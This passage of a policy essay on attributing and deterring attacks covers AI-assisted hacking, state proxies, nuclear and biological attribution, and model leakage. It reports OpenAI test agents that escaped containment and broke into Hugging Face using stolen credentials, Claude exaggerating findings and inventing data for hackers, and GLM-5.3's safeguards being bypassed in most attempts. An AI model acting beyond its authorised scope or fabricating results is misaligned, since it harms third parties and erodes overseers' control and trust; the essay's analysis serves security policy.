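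A victim would not have seen the North Korean dialect, because the operator put the Korean text through Google Translate and it disappeared in the English version. Genians could read the original only because it had the logs from the attackers' servers. Although the group was setting up private models, the operator also pasted a translated question into ChatGPT, which left some records with an American company. A more disciplined group might have left neither the server logs nor the ChatGPT records.

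GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 presumably accepted the risk of using Claude because they thought it worked better than anything they could run themselves. As open-weight models improve, fewer attackers will have to choose between a capable model and a private one.

### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models. Hugging Face could tell that the attackers were AI agents, but not who was running them. The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, which had been testing them.

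The attack on Hugging Face's main systems lasted from 11 to 13 July, although Fortune (2026) gives 9 July as the start of the wider attack. The table combines the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* with The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Detects and stops the attack | Does not know that its agents are responsible |
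| 16 | Discloses the attack, culprit unknown | Asks Hugging Face whether it was affected |
| 19 | Still does not know the culprit | Finds a security breach of its own and starts to investigate |
| 20 | Tells OpenAI that it has already cancelled some stolen login details | Realises that its agents carried out the attack |
| 21 | Says it believes OpenAI meant no harm | Announces its role publicly |

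OpenAI was best placed to find the culprit, but it made the connection only when staff at the two companies discussed the stolen login details. A developer can identify an attacker from its records only if somebody recognises the attack in them, and a company may be slow to suspect itself.

Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police without accusing anyone. If a government had insisted on naming a culprit on 17 July, China, Russia and North Korea would have been obvious suspects. The attacker had been fast and skilful, and Hugging Face stores software that many other companies use, which by the usual reasoning pointed to a foreign intelligence service or a well-organised criminal gang. Comparing the evidence against each suspect would not have helped, because the Bayes' rule calculation in the previous section works only if the real culprit is on the list.

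*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an earlier RAND exercise about a larger crisis of this kind, using a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Participants acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

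In a real crisis, the right response would depend heavily on who or what was behind the attack. Threats and sanctions might restrain a hostile government, but they would do nothing to AI agents that nobody controls. Stopping such agents could mean shutting down computers in several countries, perhaps with help from the governments that Washington would otherwise suspect. A government that isn't sure who attacked can start with measures that make sense in either case, such as repairing systems and isolating infected networks, and postpone any retaliation.

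The Hugging Face attack also raises the question of who is answerable when no person ordered an attack. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. American hacking law generally applies to people who intend to get into a system without permission, and a court can't convict an AI agent. But a company may have to pay for damage caused by its carelessness. That threat can't deter an attack nobody chose to make, but it gives companies a reason to contain their tests better.

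An AI system that had escaped all human control would have no such company behind it. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, argue that deterrence might not work at all against such a system, because it probably wouldn't share the incentives that threats rely on.

The incident also means that a government whose hackers had attacked another country could now believably claim that its test agents had escaped. Lieber and Press thought nobody would believe a leader who said that terrorists had stolen his bomb, but agents have escaped from a test. Outsiders would need access to the owner's records to check such a claim, and the owner may restrict what they see. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked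 Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore did not cover the following week, when OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents.

### Disease outbreaks and engineered DNA

People infected in a biological attack fall ill only after an incubation period, and doctors have good reason to suspect natural causes first. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Public health officials investigated and blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. Officials learned that it was an attack a year later, after Rajneesh accused members of his commune.

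The anthrax letters of 2001 were easier to recognise as an attack because some of the envelopes contained threatening notes. Even so, doctors did not diagnose the first case until 16 days after the postmark on the earliest known letters, and the FBI did not close its investigation until 2010. Its scientists found several distinctive mutations in the anthrax and looked for them in about 1,000 samples from laboratories that held the same strain. Eight samples matched, and the FBI traced all of them to a single flask at an army laboratory in Maryland.

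More than 100 people may have had access to that flask or to material from it, and genetics could not show which of them had mailed the letters. The case against Bruce Ivins, who was in charge of the flask, depended on other evidence, such as his unusual late hours in the laboratory. The FBI had earlier wrongly pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who later received a settlement of about $5.8 million from the government.

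Machine learning might speed up the search for the attacker if someone had engineered the pathogen. Genetic engineers have habits, such as reusing favourite pieces of DNA and joining them in characteristic ways. In *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (2020), Ethan Alley and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise these habits in plasmids, small rings of DNA that laboratories use as tools, from a repository where researchers share them. For plasmids outside the training data, the network's top guess among more than 1,300 laboratories was correct about 70% of the time, and the right laboratory was among its top ten guesses about 85% of the time.

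They also adjusted the network so that its confidence scores closely matched how often it was right. An investigator needs to know how likely an answer is to be right before combining it with other evidence. In a later prize competition, the Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge, the best entries raised these success rates to about 82% for the first guess and about 95% for the top ten.

In these closed tests, the programs had been trained on other DNA from the laboratories they had to name, and they could not have named a laboratory that was missing from that data. If only half of the possible culprits were in the data, a success rate of 82% would fall to 41%. The plasmids also came from ordinary research, in which nobody was trying to hide or to imitate another laboratory's style. Even a correct answer would identify only the laboratory and not the person responsible, which was the FBI's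 problem with the flask.

The anthrax used in the 2001 attacks was not engineered, so a program that looks for an engineer's habits would have found little evidence in it. AI design tools could also make engineered DNA harder to trace, because laboratories' own habits would be less visible if thousands of them let the same program design their DNA. Generous and colleagues expect slow-acting biological weapons and sophisticated cyberattacks to be among the hardest to trace.

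### Knowing who did it and proving it

AI helps investigators too. Anthropic's staff used Claude extensively to analyse the data on GTG-1002, and Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents with help from an open-weight Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Automated attacks can also leave more evidence than human ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and each action could leave a trace. Hugging Face warned, however, that defenders then have much more evidence to interpret.

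Murphy and Stone think attackers will gain more in the short term, but expect better monitoring and new methods to help defenders eventually. The balance between attackers and defenders probably also depends on who the attacker is. A careless criminal who uses a commercial model may be easier to identify than before, because the developer has records of the attack. A disciplined intelligence service that runs its own models will be harder to identify. This weakens the claim that states are safer recipients than terrorists, because that claim assumes victims can trace a serious attack to the state responsible.

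A victim may know who attacked it but be unable to convince anyone else. In the deterrence condition, this lowers *r*, the chance of retaliation, because a government that can't show its evidence will find it harder to win support for sanctions or military action. AI can therefore raise *a*, the chance of identification, and leave *r* low. Anthropic's accusation against China over GTG-1002 may be right, but foreign governments had little evidence with which to check it. Some would distrust it because it came from an American company that also benefits from publicity about what its model can do.

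AI analysis can also be unreliable evidence. When the GTG-1002 hackers used Claude, it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data. A model could make the same mistakes for an investigator, so people would have to check its conclusions against the original records before a court or a president relied on them. Generous and colleagues warn that an attacker might also use AI to spread disinformation about who was responsible. Because AI can produce convincing fakes, a guilty government can dismiss a genuine log file or intercepted call as AI-generated.

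Developers could make their accusations more convincing by letting independent analysts examine the logs in confidence. Anthropic already shares some indicators with organisations that have agreed to exchange such information. Independent review might persuade allied governments to support sanctions, but it would do less to persuade countries that trust neither the developer nor the analysts it chose.

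## States that act through proxies

A government that expects retaliation for an attack can have a proxy carry out the attack instead. A proxy is a non-state actor that a state arms, funds or directs to act on its behalf, such as a militia, a terrorist group or a gang of hackers. If victims punish only the proxy, a government with a great deal to lose can avoid retaliation while giving a dangerous capability to people who have very little to lose.

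States often act through proxies. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (Salehyan 2010) uses data on 285 rebel groups active since 1945. Foreign governments clearly supported 134 of them and allegedly supported another 30. The standard data on conflicts between states miss much of this support because they count only threats and clashes between governments' own forces. At the time, they recorded no dispute between Iran and Israel, although Iran had been backing Hezbollah and Hamas for years.

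### What sponsors gain and risk

A state that fights through a proxy saves money and its own soldiers' lives. Rebels know the terrain and the people better than a foreign army would, and other governments condemn the arming of rebels less strongly than an invasion. A proxy can also reach places where the state's own forces cannot operate.

The drawback is that the proxy has aims of its own. Economists and political scientists study such arrangements with principal–agent theory, in which one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose conduct it can't fully observe. *Agents of Destruction?* (Byman and Kreps, 2010) applies the theory to state-sponsored terrorism. A sponsor may pick an incompetent or disloyal group, or the group may use the sponsor's weapons in ways the sponsor never wanted.

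Laurent Kabila, a Congolese rebel, was a poor choice of proxy. Cuba sent Che Guevara to help him in the 1960s, and Guevara advised against further support, complaining that Kabila was too fond of drink and women. About thirty years later, Rwanda armed Kabila to overthrow a Congolese government that was helping Rwandan rebels. Kabila won, expelled his Rwandan advisers and began arming Rwandan rebels himself. Jordan had a different problem with the Palestinian fighters it hosted in the 1960s. They raided Israel without permission, which brought Israeli reprisals on Jordan, and they set up checkpoints and collected taxes as if they were the government. In 1970 the Jordanian army drove them out.

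Salehyan writes that a sponsor can control a group by choosing fighters who share its religion or ethnicity, placing advisers among them, or threatening to cut off supplies. Some sponsors give a group enough to survive but not enough to win, so that it stays dependent. The threat to cut off supplies is weaker when the group has several sponsors, as the Angolan rebel group UNITA did.

Most of these methods leave evidence. A captured adviser can reveal who sent him, and regular payments and orders create bank records and messages that an intelligence service may find. A sponsor that wants to stay hidden must therefore give up some control over its proxy.

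### Hackers for hire and hackers left alone

The same trade-off applies to hackers. In *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018; reviewed in *Projecting Power*, 2020), the cybersecurity researcher Tim Maurer distinguishes three relationships between states and hackers. A state may delegate, hiring hackers and supervising them closely. It may orchestrate, supporting hackers who share its goals but not directing each operation. Or it may tolerate criminals who attack foreigners, which Maurer calls sanctioning.

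Of the ways a state can use proxies, delegation gives it the most control but also leaves investigators the most evidence. In 2024 someone published internal documents from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for government agencies. The next year, American prosecutors charged several of its employees and said that it billed Chinese ministries between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

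Hired hackers also pursue their own interests. According to American prosecutors, two officers of Russia's security service, the FSB, used criminals to break into Yahoo in 2014. One of the criminals then searched users' emails for gift cards and credit card numbers to steal. Another lived in Canada, where police arrested him, and later pleaded guilty in the United States.

Hackers whom a state tolerates but doesn't direct leave much less evidence of its involvement, because there may be no orders to find. CYFIRMA's *Plausible Deniability in Cyberspace* (2025) describes activist hackers who serve a state's interests without formal sponsorship or instructions. But a government that gives no instructions can't choose the targets, and it may be unable to call off an attack that is about to cause a war.

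### What deniability is worth

Justin Canfil, quoted in *Projecting Power*, suggests that states use sympathetic hackers to maintain "the illusion of plausible deniability". The historians Cormac and Aldrich (2018) go further, arguing that plausible deniability barely existed even in its supposed heyday. If they are right, sponsors must gain something from denying involvement even when few people believe them.

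One benefit of acting through proxies is a milder response. In September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit the Abqaiq oil plant in Saudi Arabia and briefly halved the country's oil output. The Houthis claimed the attack, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. United Nations investigators concluded that the weapons had not come from Yemen. The United States responded mainly with sanctions and more troops, and did not bomb Iran. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan with a drone. American aircraft then struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, some of them used by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but none in Iran.

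A proxy can therefore protect its sponsor by lowering *r*, the chance of retaliation, even when *a*, the chance of identification, stays high. In the earlier example, a state that attacked openly expected a punishment of 72. Suppose that using a proxy lowers *a* only from 0.9 to 0.7 but *r* from 0.8 to 0.1, because the victim prefers to hit the proxy. With *C* still at 100, the sponsor expects a punishment of 7, which won't deter it from an attack worth 10.

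How much a proxy lowers *r* is uncertain. *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* reports experiments in which the use of proxies modestly changed how Americans reacted to hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. A president, who has to weigh the risk of a wider war, may react differently from survey respondents. That risk, rather than the Houthis' claim of responsibility, may explain the restraint toward Iran after Abqaiq.

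### Why sponsors have held back the worst weapons

Iran supplied many of Hezbollah's rockets, which Israel estimated at well over 100,000 before the fighting of 2023 and 2024, and helped the Houthis acquire ballistic missiles and long-range drones. No state sponsor is publicly known to have given a proxy a nuclear or biological weapon.

Iran had no nuclear weapons to give, so its record is little help in judging whether states give such weapons to proxies. Syria is a more informative case. It helped arm Hezbollah for decades and had a large stock of chemical weapons, but there is no good public evidence that it shared them. Pakistan has had nuclear weapons for decades and has long-standing ties to groups that attack India, such as Lashkar-e-Taiba, though it denies sponsoring terrorism.

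Lieber and Press think fear of being traced best explains why states don't give nuclear weapons to terrorists. That fear can't be the full explanation, since Iran gave the Houthis missiles with recognisably Iranian parts. The risk of being traced seems to deter a sponsor only when it also expects a ruinous response. Iran could survive the sanctions that followed the Abqaiq attack, but Pakistan could not count on surviving the response if a nuclear weapon it had supplied exploded in an American or Indian city.

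Sponsors may also doubt that they could control what the group does. American officials said in 2015 that Iran had advised the Houthis not to seize Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in 2014, and that they had seized it anyway. A sponsor can accept such disobedience far more easily from a group with rockets than from one with a nuclear bomb. But doubts about control are probably not the only reason for restraint. If they were the main reason, sponsors should have shared more with the groups they trusted most. Iran did give Hezbollah, which its Revolutionary Guards helped to found, better missiles than most of its other partners, but even Hezbollah apparently received no chemical weapons from Syria.

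A third fear is that the group will turn on its patron. Pakistan had used Jaish-e-Mohammed against India, but in December 2003 militants, some of them linked to the group, twice tried to kill President Pervez Musharraf. Pakistan also helped the Afghan Taliban for years, but in October 2025 it fought them along the border after accusing them of sheltering the Pakistani Taliban, who have killed thousands of Pakistanis. If such a group had a nuclear weapon, it could use it on Islamabad as easily as on Delhi.

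Sponsors may also have held back because the groups had little use for these weapons. Hezbollah fought Israel to a standstill in 2006 with conventional rockets and anti-tank missiles. All four explanations predict that a sponsor will keep its nuclear weapons, and too few sponsors have such weapons to tell the explanations apart. The taboo against sharing seems weaker between governments. North Korea helped Syria build a nuclear reactor, and A. Q. Khan sold his enrichment technology to governments.

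### Threatening the sponsor

Terrorists cannot easily make highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so they would have to get a bomb or its core from a state. Robert Litwak therefore argues in a study for the Wilson Center that preventing nuclear terrorism requires deterring states, even if nobody can deter the terrorists. In his account, threats of punishment should deter a government from handing over a weapon, while denial, such as guards, locks and the removal of spare uranium, should stop thieves.

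The American threat to hold such states "fully accountable" began as President Bush's warning to North Korea after its first nuclear test, in October 2006. The warning covered transfers to other states as well as to terrorists, but Washington failed to enforce it in 2007. After learning about the reactor in Syria, it took no military action, citing doubts about the intelligence, and Israel bombed the site itself.

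Litwak considers North Korea the one state that might plausibly sell a weapon to terrorists. He would replace vague wording with an explicit threat that the United States could overthrow the regime, without using nuclear weapons, if Pyongyang deliberately gave such a weapon to a non-state group.

Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, also wants to threaten North Korea but would stop short of overthrowing its government. He argues that if North Korea has handed over more than one bomb, the United States will need its leaders' help to find the others, and leaders who expect to lose power whatever they do have no reason to help. He therefore recommends firm but limited strikes on military and industrial targets.

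Litwak and Levi disagree about assurance. Litwak's larger threat should frighten Kim Jong-un more before he decides, but Levi's leaves him something to protect afterwards. A government could perhaps threaten the larger punishment and then carry out the smaller one, but Kim might expect this and discount the threat.

Levi also accepts that the United States could almost never prove that North Korea's leaders had approved a transfer. He would therefore have it retaliate on strong but imperfect evidence that the material was North Korean, whether or not anyone had authorised its release.

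### Punishing negligence

Some American politicians wanted to extend the threat to governments that merely guard their weapons badly. Senator Joe Biden wrote in 2007 that the United States should hold accountable any country that helped terrorists or was "willfully neglecting" the security of its nuclear material. Litwak quotes the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, who doubts that Pakistan would ignore another A. Q. Khan if it expected to suffer for what he sold.

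Levi thinks that threatening to punish governments for thefts of their nuclear material would make nuclear terrorism more likely. A government that discovers a theft should raise the alarm at once, but if it faces punishment, its best hope is that nobody traces the material. It also has reason to keep foreign experts out of its facilities, because what they learn while improving security could later help identify its material. The threat would add little incentive to secure material, since Russia and Pakistan already have terrorist enemies who would rather attack Moscow or Islamabad than New York. Russia also wouldn't believe that the United States would bomb it for carelessness. Levi would instead make sales of weapons and nuclear technology depend on good security, and promise governments that they won't be punished for reporting a theft.

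Litwak makes an exception for North Korea because he thinks American investigators would probably identify its material anyway, so its leaders would gain little by keeping quiet. For negligent states, he prefers to keep the phrase "fully accountable" because it frightens them without committing the United States to an attack. He accepts that threats and cooperation undermine each other, and thinks governments can manage this conflict but not resolve it.

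Levi's objection is even more serious for AI. A government that loses a model can't recover every copy, so early warning is most of what it can offer. Software companies could use the warning to fix flaws that the model might exploit, and laboratories could watch for suspicious orders of DNA. If a threat led the government to hide the loss, they would have less time to take these precautions.

### When the law treats a proxy's act as the state's

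The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drew up articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 4, anything done by an organ of the state, such as its army, counts as an act of the state. Article 8 covers private people and groups, whose acts count as the state's only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have disagreed about how much control that requires.

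In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered American support for the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. It asked whether the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras broke the law. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a demanding test. The court did not consider it enough for a state to finance, organise and equip a group, select targets and plan an operation as a whole.

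In 1999 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The state needed only "overall control" of an organised armed group, meaning that it both supported the group and helped to coordinate or plan its military activity. It did not need to have ordered the crime. The International Court of Justice rejected this approach in 2007 and kept effective control as the test for state responsibility.

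Iran's support for the Houthis would therefore not make it legally responsible for a Houthi attack unless it directed that attack. But a sponsor may still be responsible for its own conduct. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the contras, and in 2007 that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had violated its duty to prevent it. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 also requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors.

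Governments have often retaliated without meeting either test. The Taliban did not direct the September 11 attacks, but they sheltered the people who did, and President Bush said he would make no distinction between terrorists and those who harbored them. Few governments objected when the United States overthrew the Taliban. The United States later justified air strikes in Syria by arguing that the Syrian government was unwilling or unable to stop the Islamic State group, a doctrine that many states dispute.

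India's response to terrorism has changed in the same direction. It did not strike Pakistan after Lashkar-e-Taiba gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called for a neutral investigation. Two weeks after the attack, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and the two nuclear powers fought for four days. Prime Minister Narendra Modi then said that India would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them.

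Such strikes make sponsorship riskier, but they also raise *q*, the chance that a state suffers even if it refrains. A government that can't control a group on its territory may be bombed for what the group does, which gives it less reason to refuse any benefits the group offers.

### Attacks that software chooses

Nayak and colleagues argue that existing law mostly prevents a state from escaping responsibility by blaming an autonomous system. If a military cyber command releases a program that picks its own targets, Article 4 makes the state responsible, because a state organ released it. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) add in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that holding a commander criminally liable is much harder, since the program may act before the commander learns anything that would put him on notice.

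Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty clause that would make a state responsible for whatever such a system does within the limits of its authorisation, even if no human chose the target. The state could escape only by showing that it had kept the system under good control and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. They measure control with a weighted score between 0 and 1, based on how well the state understands the system, predicts it, can override it, has time to step in and can audit it afterwards. The required score is

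0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R)

where π is the probability that the target is civilian and R is the smallest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. With R = 15, an attack on a purely civilian target such as a hospital (π = 1) requires a score of 0.98. Their imagined example of a well-governed system scores only 0.91, so the exception would hardly ever excuse an attack on a hospital. The weights and the value of R are illustrative, and no court has adopted them.

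Malik and colleagues also propose requiring governments to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising such a system. They examined oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The requirement would be even less effective against Iran or North Korea, where no independent legislature could demand a notice.

These proposals cover systems that a state deploys itself. If the state gives the same program to a militia, Article 8 and the demanding test of effective control still apply.

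### Giving a proxy an AI system

In the AI-assisted operations that companies and researchers described in 2025 and 2026, GTG-1002, Kimsuky and Boko Haram all used commercial or freely available systems. None of these cases shows a state deliberately giving an AI system to a proxy, so predictions about what sponsors will do rest on how they have treated other weapons and on how AI systems work.

A proxy needs a sponsor's AI only if it can't get anything as good elsewhere. A state might offer a model without safeguards, a model trained on secret data about a rival's power grid, or access to more computing power than the proxy could buy.

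| What the sponsor provides | What the sponsor gives up | Its hold on the group afterwards | Evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | Part of its stock | The group needs more | Parts and markings in the debris |
| A nuclear weapon | One of a small number | Almost none | Material that few states could have made |
| A copy of a model | Nothing | Almost none | Little, unless someone finds the copy |
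| Remote access to a model | Some computing time | It can watch, restrict and disconnect the group | Logs, payments and network traffic |

The argument from nuclear weapons is weakest when a state gives a group a copy of its model. The state keeps the original, so inspectors would find nothing missing. If the group used the copy to help make a pathogen, scientists studying the outbreak would find nothing that could lead them to the model, in the way that isotopes in bomb material can help investigators trace the material. Even if police found the copy on a laptop, it might be an altered version of an open-weight model that anyone could have downloaded.

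Fear of being traced would then do little to restrain the sponsor, but it would still have other reasons to hold back. The group could pass its copy to the sponsor's enemies, and the sponsor couldn't cut the group off, because the model would keep working without the sponsor's help. An engineered disease might also spread to the sponsor's own people. These dangers should make a government cautious about sharing a model that helps with pathogens. They would do less to discourage sharing a model that finds software flaws, especially if the sponsor thinks its own networks are safe or expects the group to attack only a shared enemy.

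Remote access gives the sponsor much better control. The sponsor can supervise the group as an AI company supervises its customers, without sending an adviser whom the enemy might capture. This reduces the fear that has discouraged sponsors from sharing dangerous weapons. But remote access also creates records, which a victim's intelligence service might obtain by intercepting the traffic or breaking into the servers. If the records show that the sponsor approved each attack, they could even prove effective control. Remote access therefore strengthens deterrence when the victim has good intelligence and the attack takes weeks of work on the sponsor's machines. It helps much less if the sponsor rents foreign servers through a front company and deletes its logs.

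Unlike a nuclear bomb, AI models that could aid cyber or biological attacks have lawful uses, which give a state cover for supplying them to a proxy. A model that finds flaws in software also helps to fix them, and one that answers questions about viruses can help to design vaccines. A government could send such a model to a university or technology company close to the proxy group and deny knowing who would use it.

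A sponsor that mainly wants to avoid legal responsibility would do best to give its proxy a copy of the model and not ask how it will be used. The sponsor would have no logs that could leak and no control over the attacks, so a court that applied the effective control test would probably not attribute them to the state. But this is the most dangerous way to share a model, because nobody could take the copy back.

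## Whether a capability stays with the state that receives it

A government that would never arm a proxy can still lose control of a capability. Spies can steal it, insiders can sell it, a rival can imitate it, and a company can publish something equivalent. The claim that states are safer recipients than terrorists depends on none of this happening.

### The A. Q. Khan network

In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took Urenco's centrifuge designs home and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. Then he sold the technology abroad. According to the Arms Control Association, he helped Iran from the late 1980s until at least the mid-1990s, and Libya from the early 1990s until perhaps 2002.

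Libya received centrifuges, low-enriched uranium and a design for a nuclear weapon. Some sources reported that the design contained Chinese text, which would fit a long-standing rumour that China had given it to Pakistan. If so, Libya obtained plans that China had shared with only one ally. Khan's suppliers also built equipment in South Africa for a Libyan plant with 1,000 centrifuges. The plant could have made enough uranium for several bombs a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

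The network collapsed after the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya, made an unscheduled stop at the Italian port of Taranto on 4 October 2003 (RUSI, *AQ Khan Redux?*). Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television that the sales were "invariably initiated at my behest" (quoted in Clary 2004, *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart*). President Musharraf pardoned him. Iran kept what it had bought, and its first enrichment plant ran on centrifuges of the type Khan had sold.

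It is still unclear how far Khan acted alone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* reports that he exchanged centrifuge blueprints for North Korean missile technology, which would have benefited the Pakistani state as well as Khan. Frontline World notes that Pakistani and American officials had heard hints of his business for years, yet Musharraf confronted him only after the ship was seized. Khan was a national hero, so strict supervision would have been politically difficult.

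Khan's network is strong evidence that dangerous technology leaks out of states, but much weaker evidence that it reaches terrorists, because all of his known customers were governments. A terrorist cell could hardly have run a plant with 1,000 centrifuges. In August 2001 two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, who were not part of Khan's network, discussed nuclear weapons with Osama bin Laden, but there is no public evidence that he got anything he could use.

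### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, found a flaw in the way Windows computers share files and wrote a program, EternalBlue, to break in through it. On 14 April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

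WannaCry began to spread on 12 May, 28 days after the leak. The North Korean hackers behind it used EternalBlue to spread it from one computer to the next. It disrupted hospitals across England, which cancelled thousands of appointments. On 27 June, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, which combined EternalBlue with stolen passwords and so could also infect patched computers. Criminals used the exploit too, for instance to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

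The two most damaging attacks came from states, one of them North Korea. A capability that leaks from a cautious government may do the most harm when a reckless government uses it, before any terrorist does.

A state can also give away a cyber weapon by using it. The security company Symantec found that Chinese hackers had used versions of other NSA tools in 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published them, and suggested that the hackers had copied the tools from an NSA attack. An AI model is safer in this respect because it can stay on its owner's servers during use, but the victim may still be able to capture and reuse the attack programs it writes.

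### Why software leaks more easily than uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a first bomb needs about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Guards can weigh their stock and notice that some is missing, and border officials have some chance of detecting a shipment. Khan's customers also needed thousands of precisely made parts, which intelligence agencies could intercept in transit. Drawings were harder to control. Investigators later found digital plans for a compact warhead on computers belonging to Swiss members of the network, and they could not know how many other copies existed.

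An AI model resembles the drawings more than the centrifuges. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little more than two hours. The owner still has the original and may never notice the theft. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying takes about 93 days, so a model's size gives some protection against theft over a network, but not against an employee who can plug in a drive.

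A rival can also imitate a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The imitator needs no more access than a customer has, but it does need a reasonably good model to start from and enough computing power to train it. If the original model refuses to discuss pathogens, its answers will not teach that subject directly, but they can still improve the imitator's general reasoning or programming.

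North Korean operatives also apply for remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, using software to change their faces on camera and language models to answer technical questions. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* describes research by the security company TrendAI that found these applicants increasingly target AI companies. An operative whose job gave them access could copy a model or the code used to train it.

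### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

None of this is necessary if someone publishes a model with the same capabilities. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a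 closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in that simulation than a closed model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking when it came out.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results, so they don't show how far open models trail closed ones in biology. AISI also did not assume that open models would soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, closed models that in April had greatly improved on their predecessors at hacking.

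In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, after a two-week delay for more safety testing. In Anthropic's tests, the model produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Its authors work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous.

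Other estimates are broadly similar. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems at hacking. Barry's October estimate for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer lag for the same model. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months in a study of earlier models, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

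The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Models may do better on public tests because they have seen similar problems in training. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes a test in which the security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also relied on remembered code, so it is unclear how much this distorts the comparison.

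All of these figures compare models that companies have released. A developer may use a closed model internally for months before selling access to it, and an intelligence agency may never reveal that it has one. The lag also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best work, and it could grow quickly if Beijing told them to stop.

### What a small group can do with an open model

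The lag gives a rough date by which a terrorist group could download a model with a given ability. The group still has to run the model and turn its output into an attack.

A model with a trillion parameters needs a server with several specialised processors, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best AI systems within a year, according to an August 2025 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The estimate also concerns general performance, and a small model may fall further behind in long, multi-step attacks.

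A group can also rent computing power. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models it used. Almost anyone could afford an attempt at these prices. But renting creates payment records and gives the company that owns the computers a chance to notice what the group is doing, so a group that wants complete privacy has to buy its own hardware or use a weaker model.

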